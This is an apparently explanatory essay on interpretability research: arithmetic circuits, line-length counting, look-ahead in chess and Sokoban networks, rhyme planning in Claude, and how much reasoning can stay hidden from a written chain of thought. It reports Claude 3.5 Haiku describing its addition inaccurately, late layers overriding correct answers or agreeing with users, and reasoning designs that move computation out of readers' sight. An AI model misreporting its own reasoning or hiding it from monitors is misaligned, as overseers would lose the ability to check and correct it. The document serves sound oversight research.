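These are toy networks with a single task. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for something similar in three ordinary language models with six to eight billion parameters, using every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number partly by its size, along a straight line, and partly by its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and they use that word for the whole arrangement.

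In the sum 36 + 59, the number 36 starts at the same place as 6, 16 and 26 on the circle that repeats every 10. Adding 59 moves the position forward nine places, from 6 to 5. On the circle that repeats every 2, the position moves from even to odd, and on the one that repeats every 100, it moves from 36 to 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that this resembles decimal notation, whose digits also combine a cycle of ten with a cycle of a hundred.

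To check that the models use the helix, researchers replaced the activations for a number with values from a helix formula with only nine terms. These values restored the models' preference for the right answer almost as well as the real activations did. Values from a smooth curve without circles did much worse, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect.

In GPT-J, the model Kantamneni and Tegmark studied most, attention heads carry the two helices to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle layers combine the two helices using the same trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate them, so the method is still unknown. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama-3.1-8B, which was the best of the three models at addition and got 98% of sums right. That model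 may well use other methods alongside the helix.

Two studies from 2026 make it harder to infer how a model calculates from a circle in its representation of numbers. The first, *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found signs of cycles of 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined, including simple word statistics with no model. Fu and colleagues then trained an older kind of recurrent network and a transformer on the same text. The cycle of 10 was stronger in the recurrent network, yet a probe recovered a number's last digit from that network no better than chance. Fu and colleagues therefore say that such cycles are not reliable evidence that a model has learned modular structure, and they name Nanda and colleagues among those who drew that conclusion. The criticism seems a little harsh on Nanda and colleagues, who also removed the frequencies and found that the network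 failed.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant activations from this question into a plain sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The same 28 neurons do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. Language models also represent the months in a circle, which seems suited to rotation, but these neurons use the circles for ordinary numbers instead.

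Many people would also answer the question by turning August into 8, so the model's steps here were closer to a person's than its representation of months suggested. Knowing the steps also helped to locate a fault. Llama often gets the month wrong for questions like "twenty months after October", but in 63% of the tests on such failures, the activations contained the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month.

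### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues traced features in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that the model computes the sum along parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features that respond to the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path calculates the exact last digit, regardless of the numbers' size. One feature responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and it activates another for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together favour 95.

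People who learned their addition tables also know without calculating that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But in the schoolbook method, they must carry the 1 from 15 before they can finish the tens column. The method traced in the model has no carrying step. Its rough estimate covers the whole sum, so once the model has the last digit, it can get the tens digit from the estimate.

This picture fits the helix fairly well, since a circle that repeats every 10 encodes the last digit and the line encodes the rough size. But the two studies used different models, so the agreement is only suggestive.

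The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, where an interval of 38 or 39 minutes began at minute 6 and should therefore end at minute 45. It was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead, so the feature does supply the last digit of the year. How the model determines that a citation requires addition is still unknown.

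### The model's account of its own sum

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This method is correct, but it doesn't match what they had found in the activations. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before.

One explanation for the mismatch between how the model adds and how it describes adding is that it learned the two skills differently. It learned to describe addition from texts in which people describe it, but it learned to add because training adjusted its parameters until its predictions improved, which didn't require it to describe its own method.

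The reply is a good justification, since anyone can follow it and confirm that the answer is 95. But a supervisor who took it as a report of what the model did could be misled about which mistakes to expect. They might treat 41 + 52 as safe because there is nothing to carry. If the model estimates the size and the last digit separately, however, a bad enough estimate of the size could make any answer wrong by ten.

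*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a critique of reading models' written reasoning as an explanation, argues that transformers compute many things in parallel, while words come one after another. The computation and the written reasoning will therefore probably keep diverging as models grow. Parallel computation does make a full account harder to give, but it can't be the whole reason for the mismatch here, because the model could have given a short, true answer by writing that the sum was somewhere near 92 and had to end in 5.

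The example doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, because there is no evidence that it had a truer account to give. It also doesn't show that the model produced the explanation without using the addition features, because Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation behind the answer, not the later forward passes that generated the explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes a standard of evidence for claims about self-explanation, notes that a model can omit a cause for two reasons. The passes that produce the explanation may never use the cause, or they may use it without naming it, and the transcript looks the same either way.

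One sum in one model cannot establish that models never carry. *Close enough?* (2026), an investigation of multiplication errors, describes earlier work on sums of around ten digits. In that work, wrong digits tended to be off by one because noise had pushed an internal carry signal over a boundary. The process also differs when a model works through a long sum in writing before it answers, because the carried digits become input to its later passes.

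Explanations can also be useful when they are incomplete. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models predicted how another model would answer altered versions of a question. Their accuracy was 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points higher when they could see that model's explanation of its original answer. A particular explanation can still be highly misleading, as was one that Claude Opus 4.5 gave in the same study for a dilemma about whether a car should swerve. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether training could make such explanations more accurate, on the theory that a model may have better access to its own internals than other models do.

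### Counting characters on a curve

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. A person can see when a line is nearly full. But a language model receives each token as a number that doesn't show how many letters the token has, so it has to learn the lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku starts new lines in the right places.

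Suppose the lines have room for 50 characters and the current one has reached 42. If the next word is "tin", the word and the space before it bring the line to 46, which fits. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. To get this right it needs the number of characters so far, the width of the lines and the length of a word that it hasn't yet written. (Choosing a word in advance is a form of internal look-ahead.)

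The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, nearly all of which fitted into six dimensions. Because the curve bends back and forth, it keeps neighbouring counts apart without large activations or many dimensions. A straight line with 150 positions would have to be very long to keep 41 distinct from 42, which would require large activations, and these cause trouble in a transformer. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

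A linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, even though the model's representations of the counts don't lie on a straight line. The probe's accuracy alone would not have revealed their shape.

The curve also lets the model compare the character count with the line width, which it stores on a separate curve at the token that ends each line. An attention head finds relevant earlier tokens by transforming the activations at the current token and at earlier ones, then measuring how well they line up. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose transformation twists one curve against the other, so that each character count lines up with a width slightly larger than itself. Before the twist, the similarity between matching points on the two curves is at most about 0.25, where 1 is perfect alignment. After it, the similarity between the offset points is almost 1. These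 heads therefore respond when the line is nearly full, whatever its width.

One such head isn't precise enough, since its output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model uses a set of about three heads, each with a different offset, and their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter. In later layers, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate most of the words that fit from those that don't.

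When the researchers removed the six dimensions, the model's predictions got much worse where a new line was due and hardly changed elsewhere. Inserting a different count changed whether the model started a new line. The researchers also used their explanation to build an illusion. The heads that count from the last line ending sometimes count from "@@" instead, because it marks a starting point in records of changes to code. Putting "@@" into ordinary prose, without changing the line's length, disrupted the model's decision about whether to start a new line. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

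Gurnee and colleagues first tried to solve the problem with probes and interventions, and made little progress. They trained probes for a mixture of character count and line width because they didn't yet know that the model represented the two separately. They also didn't expect the line width to appear only at the ends of lines. They made progress with a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, which had 10 million features and learned without labels. It broke the curve into ten features, each active over a range of counts, with two or three active at a time. Together, the ten features reconstruct the curve quite well.

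But a list of ten features doesn't show that they belong to one curve, or that an attention head works by twisting it. The researchers call this a complexity tax, meaning that the list is true but needlessly complicated. Even the list was confusing at first, because dozens of features all seemed vaguely related to line endings. Their roles became clear only when the team tested them on text it had wrapped at known widths.

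### What made these procedures readable

All these explanations depended on knowing the right answer. Nanda and colleagues could run every pair of numbers through their network. Gurnee and colleagues could wrap a text at any width and label every token with its exact count. With these labels, a researcher can see which quantity a pattern follows, change the pattern, and predict what the model should do next.

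The range of inputs was also narrow. The helix describes addition up to 99 + 99 and may not explain much about how models add larger numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), a study of whether models learn rules, reports that training can improve a model's internal geometry of numbers while its accuracy collapses on sums with more digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that even with small numbers, the helix captured less of what their models used to divide by 5 or multiply by 1.5.

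Gurnee and colleagues think their geometric approach would be hard to apply to concepts more complex than a count. Lindsey and colleagues could plot their addition features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly which sums activated each feature, but nobody could make such a chart for a feature that helps a model judge whether a contract is fair.

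## Looking ahead and simulating outcomes inside the network

Some neural networks compute possible future steps or outcomes within their layers before they act, which is called internal look-ahead. Good chess players do something similar when they imagine possible positions before they move. The best move can depend on positions that have not arisen yet, whereas a sum or a character count depends only on what is already in the text.

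### What counts as looking ahead

A chess program that gives up a knight and delivers checkmate on its next turn may not have looked ahead. It may have memorised the sacrifice from a similar position in its training data, or followed a rule of thumb, such as favouring checks near a badly guarded king, without representing the checkmate.

The foresight could also come from outside the network. Chess engines often combine a neural network with a conventional search program, which tries out sequences of moves and uses the network to assess the resulting positions. The search program can log every position it visits, so people can check which ones it examined, but look-ahead inside the network produces no such log.

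Researchers can rule out the search program as the source of a move by switching it off, but they need evidence from inside the network to rule out memory and rules of thumb. If a network looks ahead, its activations should contain information about later moves, which researchers can test with a probe. Changing that information should also change the move the network makes now, which they can test with a causal intervention. Both tests are most informative in positions where simple rules give the wrong answer. Extra time to compute should also help a network that looks ahead but do little for one that recalls a stored answer.

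Planning and search require more than looking ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "search" for generating several partial or complete plans and selecting the one with the best predicted outcome. By this definition, a network that looks ahead along only one line of play is not searching.

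### Two moves into the future

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine at the time. The researchers examined its network without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that takes in a board position and gives a probability for each legal move. Even with one forward pass per move, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which few human players reach. It treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so researchers can examine the activations for a single square.

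The team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with only one winning first move. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple rules might be enough to solve them. They also discarded the ones that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

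If Leela looks ahead to the rook move, the activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They chose changes that affected Leela strongly but the weaker network only slightly, so that the test would detect more than simple rules. Then they copied the activations for one square at a time from the altered run into the original one.

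Copying the activations for the third move's landing square in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. The altered square and the first move's landing square also matter, as expected. The most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle had a smaller average effect, equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues zeroed only the number that controls this connection, one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections all at once had a much smaller effect.

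Other heads follow how particular pieces move, linking squares a knight's move apart, for example, or squares along a rook's path. The researchers used longer puzzles to test whether these heads help Leela work out what a piece could do after the third move. When they blocked information about that piece's later effects, the right move's chances fell by a similarly large amount in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece had little effect.

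Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, given the landing square of the first. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters.

These results are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in some difficult positions. They are weaker evidence about its ordinary play, because one kind of puzzle was overrepresented in the selection. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker where the two squares differed.

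A person would probably imagine Black's capture before the rook move that follows it. But Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect for the opponent's reply. They suggest that the reply may have been obvious in most of these puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that probes could recover some information about the opponent's moves, but interventions gave no clear sign that Leela used it directly.

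Cruz also examined moves further ahead. The fifth move affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle, but the signal for the seventh was weak, and the network seems to be near the limit of its look-ahead there. In 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the network takes at least two possible futures into account.

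### Right moves that the network abandons

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, show that Leela can find the right move internally and still play a different one. They took the activations after each layer and skipped the later layers to see which move the network would have chosen at that point. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

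The look-ahead itself had worked. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the original study's tests on these puzzles and found much the same pattern. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solved. The network has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of the abandoned puzzles this estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move Leela played.

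The last layers seem to override the look-ahead with a preference for safe play. About 87% of the abandoned solutions involved a sacrifice, and in roughly two-thirds of the puzzles Leela played a quiet move instead. When the researchers changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it played the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 more but failed on 129 that it had solved before.

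This preference may well be useful in ordinary games, where sacrifices are often mistakes. Without its last layer, the network was about 600 rating points weaker in the researchers' tournament. Training didn't directly teach it to abandon these solutions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, the search favoured the right move in 99.4% of the abandoned puzzles. The network had probably learned a habit that worked in its training games and applied it in positions where it failed.

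A reviewer who saw only the quiet move would naturally conclude that Leela had missed the checkmate. Sandmann and colleagues cite work that found something similar in language models. Correct answers appeared in the middle layers, but late layers replaced them, either because the prompt contained false examples or because the model tended to agree with the user.

### Plans laid out on a grid

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until they are all on marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible. Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues studied agents (systems that choose actions) that had learned the game by trial and error. The agents have no built-in model of what each move will do. Each uses a small recurrent network that runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its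 activations over to the next move.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the activations for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The predictions, drawn as arrows, formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some levels, the arrows first followed a shorter route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. Several paths grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, whereas a person would probably work on one box at a time.

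To check that the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the agent's activations to erase the short route and mark the start of the long one. When they edited the third layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size had the same effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

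These levels were simple and handmade. Taufeeque and colleagues tested a similar agent on hard levels from a standard collection. A probe could predict how boxes would move up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing a box's planned direction was less reliable than on the handmade levels. It produced the intended move 49% of the time on average, partly because the agent seemed to resist pushes that would trap the box. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted a test as a success if at least one edit to a safe alternative direction worked. When they stopped editing, the agent usually returned to a better plan.

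Extra time improved the plans. When Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the arrows became better predictions of its later actions. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, with larger gains on harder levels. Part of the benefit came from levels where placing the first box too soon can block the others. Without the extra time, the agent placed that box about four steps too early.

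The agent had learned to give itself more time. It sometimes walked in circles before making a move it couldn't undo, and its plan changed 60% faster while it circled. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing.

### How the Sokoban network makes its plans

Some of the same researchers later read the plans without a probe, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Each layer of the network has 32 channels, and each channel stores one number for every square on the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 held parts of the plan. In one of these, a high value on a square means that a box there will move right.

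They then erased the information the network had stored in these channels from earlier steps. The solve rate dropped by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Editing the channels directly also changed the agent's actions more reliably than editing through the earlier probes. The probes had drawn partly on channels that were correlated with the plan but didn't help produce the action.

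The researchers knew where in the network the plan was, so they could work out from the weights how it develops. The network first marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets. One set of weights then extends each path in a straight line, and a weaker set lets it turn. Walls create negative values that spread back along a path and erase it, so that another path can replace it. If two routes leave a box in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the slightly stronger one remains. In a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active when the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression.

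The network favours short routes because they connect sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the plan itself records a route's length, even though training penalised the agent for every step. They argue that the network pursues goals by internal reasoning and that its internal measure of a good plan differs from the training reward, though harmlessly in this case.

It is debatable whether this counts as search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not search, which they defined as generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They had found no representation of each plan's value and no evidence that the agent held two plans at once. The mechanism they described a year later comes much closer to their definition, because partial routes compete and the network selects one. However, the only "value"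 involved is the strength of an activation.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model could write a rhyming poem by improvising each line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to work this way. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The activations suggested that the model already represented "rabbit" as a possible final word before it wrote the second line. At the line break, features for words that rhyme with "it" activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". The rabbit features then contributed to the final word and to the word "like" in the middle of the line, which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

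The researchers tested this by changing the features. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that suppressing "rabbit" made the line end with "habit", and suppressing the rhyme feature made it end with "jaguar". In another test, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both candidates and inserted features for "green" from a different poem. This changed the model's predicted final word only when they did it at the line break.

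The researchers then inserted planned words into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. It usually rewrote the line to fit that word. For example, after a first line about moonlight, inserting "green" produced a line about a meadow.

These interventions are strong evidence that the model can choose a word in advance and write towards it. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or their method may have missed the plan.

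Later work has tried to make the tests stricter. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if a representation of a future token is active early and influences all the tokens that lead up to it. A model that represents a rhyme early but doesn't use it to choose the rest of the line fails this test. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places where a probe can read a coming rhyme unusually well from places where replacing the activations changes the rhyme.

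Planning of this sort may be common. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, both when they wrote rhymes and when they answered questions. Planning in an answer can involve looking only one word ahead. For example, a model that is going to answer "elephant" should write "an" first, so it helps to have the noun ready before writing the article.

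Planning a word is far simpler than simulating an outcome, which would require a model to represent how a situation would change if it took a certain action. These rhyme experiments don't test for that. Belief states also differ from simulation, since they describe the present rather than the result of a possible action. The Sokoban network is a better candidate for simulation, because its weights capture which square a push leads to and which pushes the walls prevent.

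### Are these networks just following rules of thumb?

A sceptic could argue that a network like Leela contains thousands of local rules and that researchers mistake their combined effect for foresight. For instance, a rule that gives weight to a rook's access to an unguarded square near the king would make h4 important without representing a sequence of moves. A probe could then predict the rook move because the rule had picked out the same square.

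Some of Cruz's results fit this reading. The attention head that carries information back from later moves responds to particular patterns of landing squares, whether they occur at the start of a sequence or later. It also matters more when checkmate is near, while another head is more active in other positions. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't determine whether Leela plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

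The original chess experiments still count against the sceptic's view. Jenner and colleagues chose positions that defeated a weaker network and board changes that barely affected that network, so the rules involved can't be very simple. They also showed that Leela relies on information about what a piece could do after its future move. A collection of rules could explain this only if some of them dealt with consequences several moves away, and such rules would do much of what look-ahead does.

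The abandoned checkmates suggest that Leela uses both look-ahead and general preferences. Its look-ahead finds a winning sacrifice, but a general preference for safety then overrides it. Showing that a network can look ahead therefore doesn't show that look-ahead determines its final choice.

The strongest evidence against memorised answers comes from Sokoban. Bush and colleagues' agent formed sensible plans in levels with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared, neither of which it had seen in training. After Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level, which is hard to explain by remembered positions.

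Yet the weights that extend a path are local rules, each applying to a small patch of the board. The network produces a plan for the whole level by applying them repeatedly. So the sceptic can be right that the parts are only local rules, even though the network as a whole plans. Whether those rules combine correctly in unfamiliar situations matters more for predicting the network's behaviour. Cruz suggests testing Leela on versions of chess with slightly different rules, which would be a good way to find out.

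### Reading a plan before the act

A log of the agent's moves in the Sokoban level with two equal routes would show the route it took, but not that the other route had been almost as active until the network suppressed it. The poem about the carrot likewise contains no trace of "habit". If an AI agent considered deleting a customer's records and then chose something else, its actions and chain of thought might both look ordinary. No study described here has found a model doing this, but the options that models rejected in simpler tasks did not appear in their outputs.

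When a network stores its plan in a stable format, supervisors can read the plan before it is carried out, which they can rarely do with people. The Sokoban channels keep their meaning from one level to the next, so a monitor could detect that the agent was planning to push a box into a corner and stop it well before it got there.

Lookahead is unusually easy to study in Sokoban and chess because both networks arrange their activations by square, which gave researchers a good idea of where to look for information about a move. Language has no equivalent of the board, so researchers have to find the right place some other way. In a poem, it turned out to be the line break, but there may be no equally obvious place to look in a model writing a contract or managing a project.

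Plans also change. The Sokoban agent revises its route as it goes, and Leela can reverse a good decision in its final layer. A monitor should therefore treat a plan as tentative and keep reading until the system acts. Editing a plan once may also fail to redirect the system, since the Sokoban agent tended to replan when the researchers stopped interfering.

### How far ahead networks can see

The experiments show look-ahead over one line of verse in Claude 3.5 Haiku and over about seven moves in Leela, though the signal is weak for the last moves. The look-ahead in Sokoban covers 50 steps, but each step is a move to a neighbouring square on a small board that the agent can see in full and that only the agent changes. The agent also refines its plan between moves, so it doesn't have to work out the whole plan at once.

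It is a much larger claim, and still conjecture, that an advanced AI system could simulate a long negotiation in a fraction of a second, try several opening offers, and write only the best one. A transformer can take only a limited number of successive steps in a single pass, though a large one might examine many short possibilities in parallel. More computation could let it look further ahead, and how it gets that computation affects what supervisors can notice. For example, the Sokoban agent visibly walked in circles when it needed longer to think.

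## How much reasoning can happen without being written down

Unlike the Sokoban agent, a standard transformer can't take extra time before it acts, because every forward pass uses the same layers, whether the next token is easy or hard. It can take more successive steps only by writing some of them down. The longest chain of steps it can complete without writing any down therefore limits how much step-by-step reasoning can be missing from the text that supervisors read.

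### Why long chains of reasoning go through the text

Suppose a transformer with 26 layers reads a text of 32,000 tokens. Each layer processes every token, which takes more than 800,000 computations in total, but most of them happen in parallel. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a chain of computations in which each depends on the one before can span at most 26 layers, however long the text is.

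A thousand clerks can check a thousand invoices in the time it takes one clerk to check one, but extra clerks won't help if ten managers must each comment on a contract after reading the previous manager's comments. Parallel work can shorten some tasks that look sequential, as when a network groups swaps together instead of following them one at a time, but other tasks probably have no such shortcut. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites a 1987 result about planning when actions have uncertain outcomes. If some widely believed conjectures are true, no shallow computation of reasonable size can solve this problem in general. So a network with limited depth should struggle to do much planning in one pass.

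Writing a token lets a model continue a chain of reasoning, but the token carries much less information than the model's activations can hold. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so one token can carry at most 18 bits. The activations that the last layer computes for that token are 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, which can hold about a thousand times as much. Attention also lets the model use intermediate results from earlier tokens, but each layer's results are available only to higher layers. A result from the last layer can therefore reach the first layer only through the written token.

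### Measuring the longest hidden chain

The number of layers is a rough guide to how long a hidden chain can be, but engineers don't agree on what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues borrow a stricter measure from the theory of computation. They treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which combines two numbers (by adding or multiplying them, for example) or applies a simple function to one. The depth of the circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair.

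The same function can have many circuits, so the depth of a network that computes the function f is that of its shallowest reasonable circuit:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of ( max over paths P in C of Length(P) )

Here C can be any circuit that computes f, as long as its size is at most polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. Without this limit, the shallowest circuit might be a huge lookup table with an answer for every possible input.

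Researchers then mark the points in the circuit that people can read, usually the input, the output and any written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next. If a standard transformer writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning, its whole computation can be very deep, but its opaque serial depth is only that of a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want AI systems to combine deep reasoning with short hidden stretches.

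Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but the depth of any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. The obvious choice is the circuit that the network's own code describes. The algorithm works backwards from a readable output, adding each operation's depth to that of its deepest input and stopping at readable points. Adding n numbers counts as a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

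Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add up | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
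| Total | | | | 9 |

The four units in a layer work in parallel, so they add no more depth than one unit would.

The same method applies to Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four cover the whole text, so each has a depth of 151 + 2 log₂ T, where T is the text's length in tokens. Reading in the token and scoring the possible next ones adds 48. The total is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, or 4,490 for the longest text the model accepts.

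| Model | Upper bound for a text of T tokens | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the smallest model's depth, so the model can take hardly any more successive steps on a very long prompt than on a short one.

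These figures are upper bounds, and a more careful search for a shallower circuit can lower them. The researchers also wrote a program that computes the bound in seconds, but it misses some simplifications that a person would notice, so it gives a higher figure of 5,728 for Gemma 3 1B. Another team got 1,954 for the same model by allowing each operation to do slightly more and using further shortcuts.

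Even the exact depth would not measure how much a model thinks. Most of the computational steps are routine sums and rescaling, and a single step of reasoning, such as going from Dallas to Texas, presumably takes many of them. The bound also depends only on the network's design, so it is the same whether the network is trained or has random parameters.

Comparisons between models also need care. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded that mixture-of-experts designs are probably shallower. But their mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and they measured it on much shorter texts. Engels, McDougall and colleagues later ran the same program on Gemma 4 for *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) and got the opposite ordering. The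 program gave 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, which uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters at a time, and 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B.

### Designs that lengthen the chain

Exact counts matter less when two designs differ in how their depth grows. In the table below, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens in the text, D the number of activations per token, and K the number of hidden reasoning steps. The formulas leave out constant factors.

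| Design | What can continue the hidden chain | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Nothing beyond one pass | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | A state passed from each token to the next | (L + T) log D |
| Continuous latent chain of thought | Last-layer activations, fed back K times | K × L(log T + log D) |
| Unreadable persistent memory | Activations stored from earlier sessions | No limit set by L, T or D |

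The formula for a recurrent network describes the worst case, in which the chain of computation runs the whole length of the text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a shallow parallel circuit can compute the same result as newer recurrent designs such as DeltaNet. These designs therefore have only moderately greater depth than a transformer, even though in practice they usually run one token at a time.

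Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a model carries forward as activations instead of text. In COCONUT, a method that researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, the model ends each reasoning step by feeding its last layer's activations back in as the next input, instead of choosing a token. A thousand such steps multiply the depth by about a thousand. For a model the size of Gemma 3 1B, that would raise the upper bound on depth from 4,490 to about 4.5 million.

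A model can also do unwritten reasoning while it writes ordinary text. The design in *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) still produces a token at every step, but combines it with the previous top-layer activations before the next pass. The activations supply the content, and the token only adjusts how strongly each part comes through. *Full-bandwidth transformer* presents this partly as a way to reduce the pressure on the model to put its intermediate results into words. Someone reading the output would see normal sentences but could not directly see the activations, which can carry much more information than the tokens.

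*Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a newer version that also feeds back the results of individual steps inside the layers. One reason the paper gives is that a single token is a poor record of what the model computed. If a model gives almost equal probability to "rabbit" and "habit", the word it writes doesn't show that the choice was close, but the activations do.

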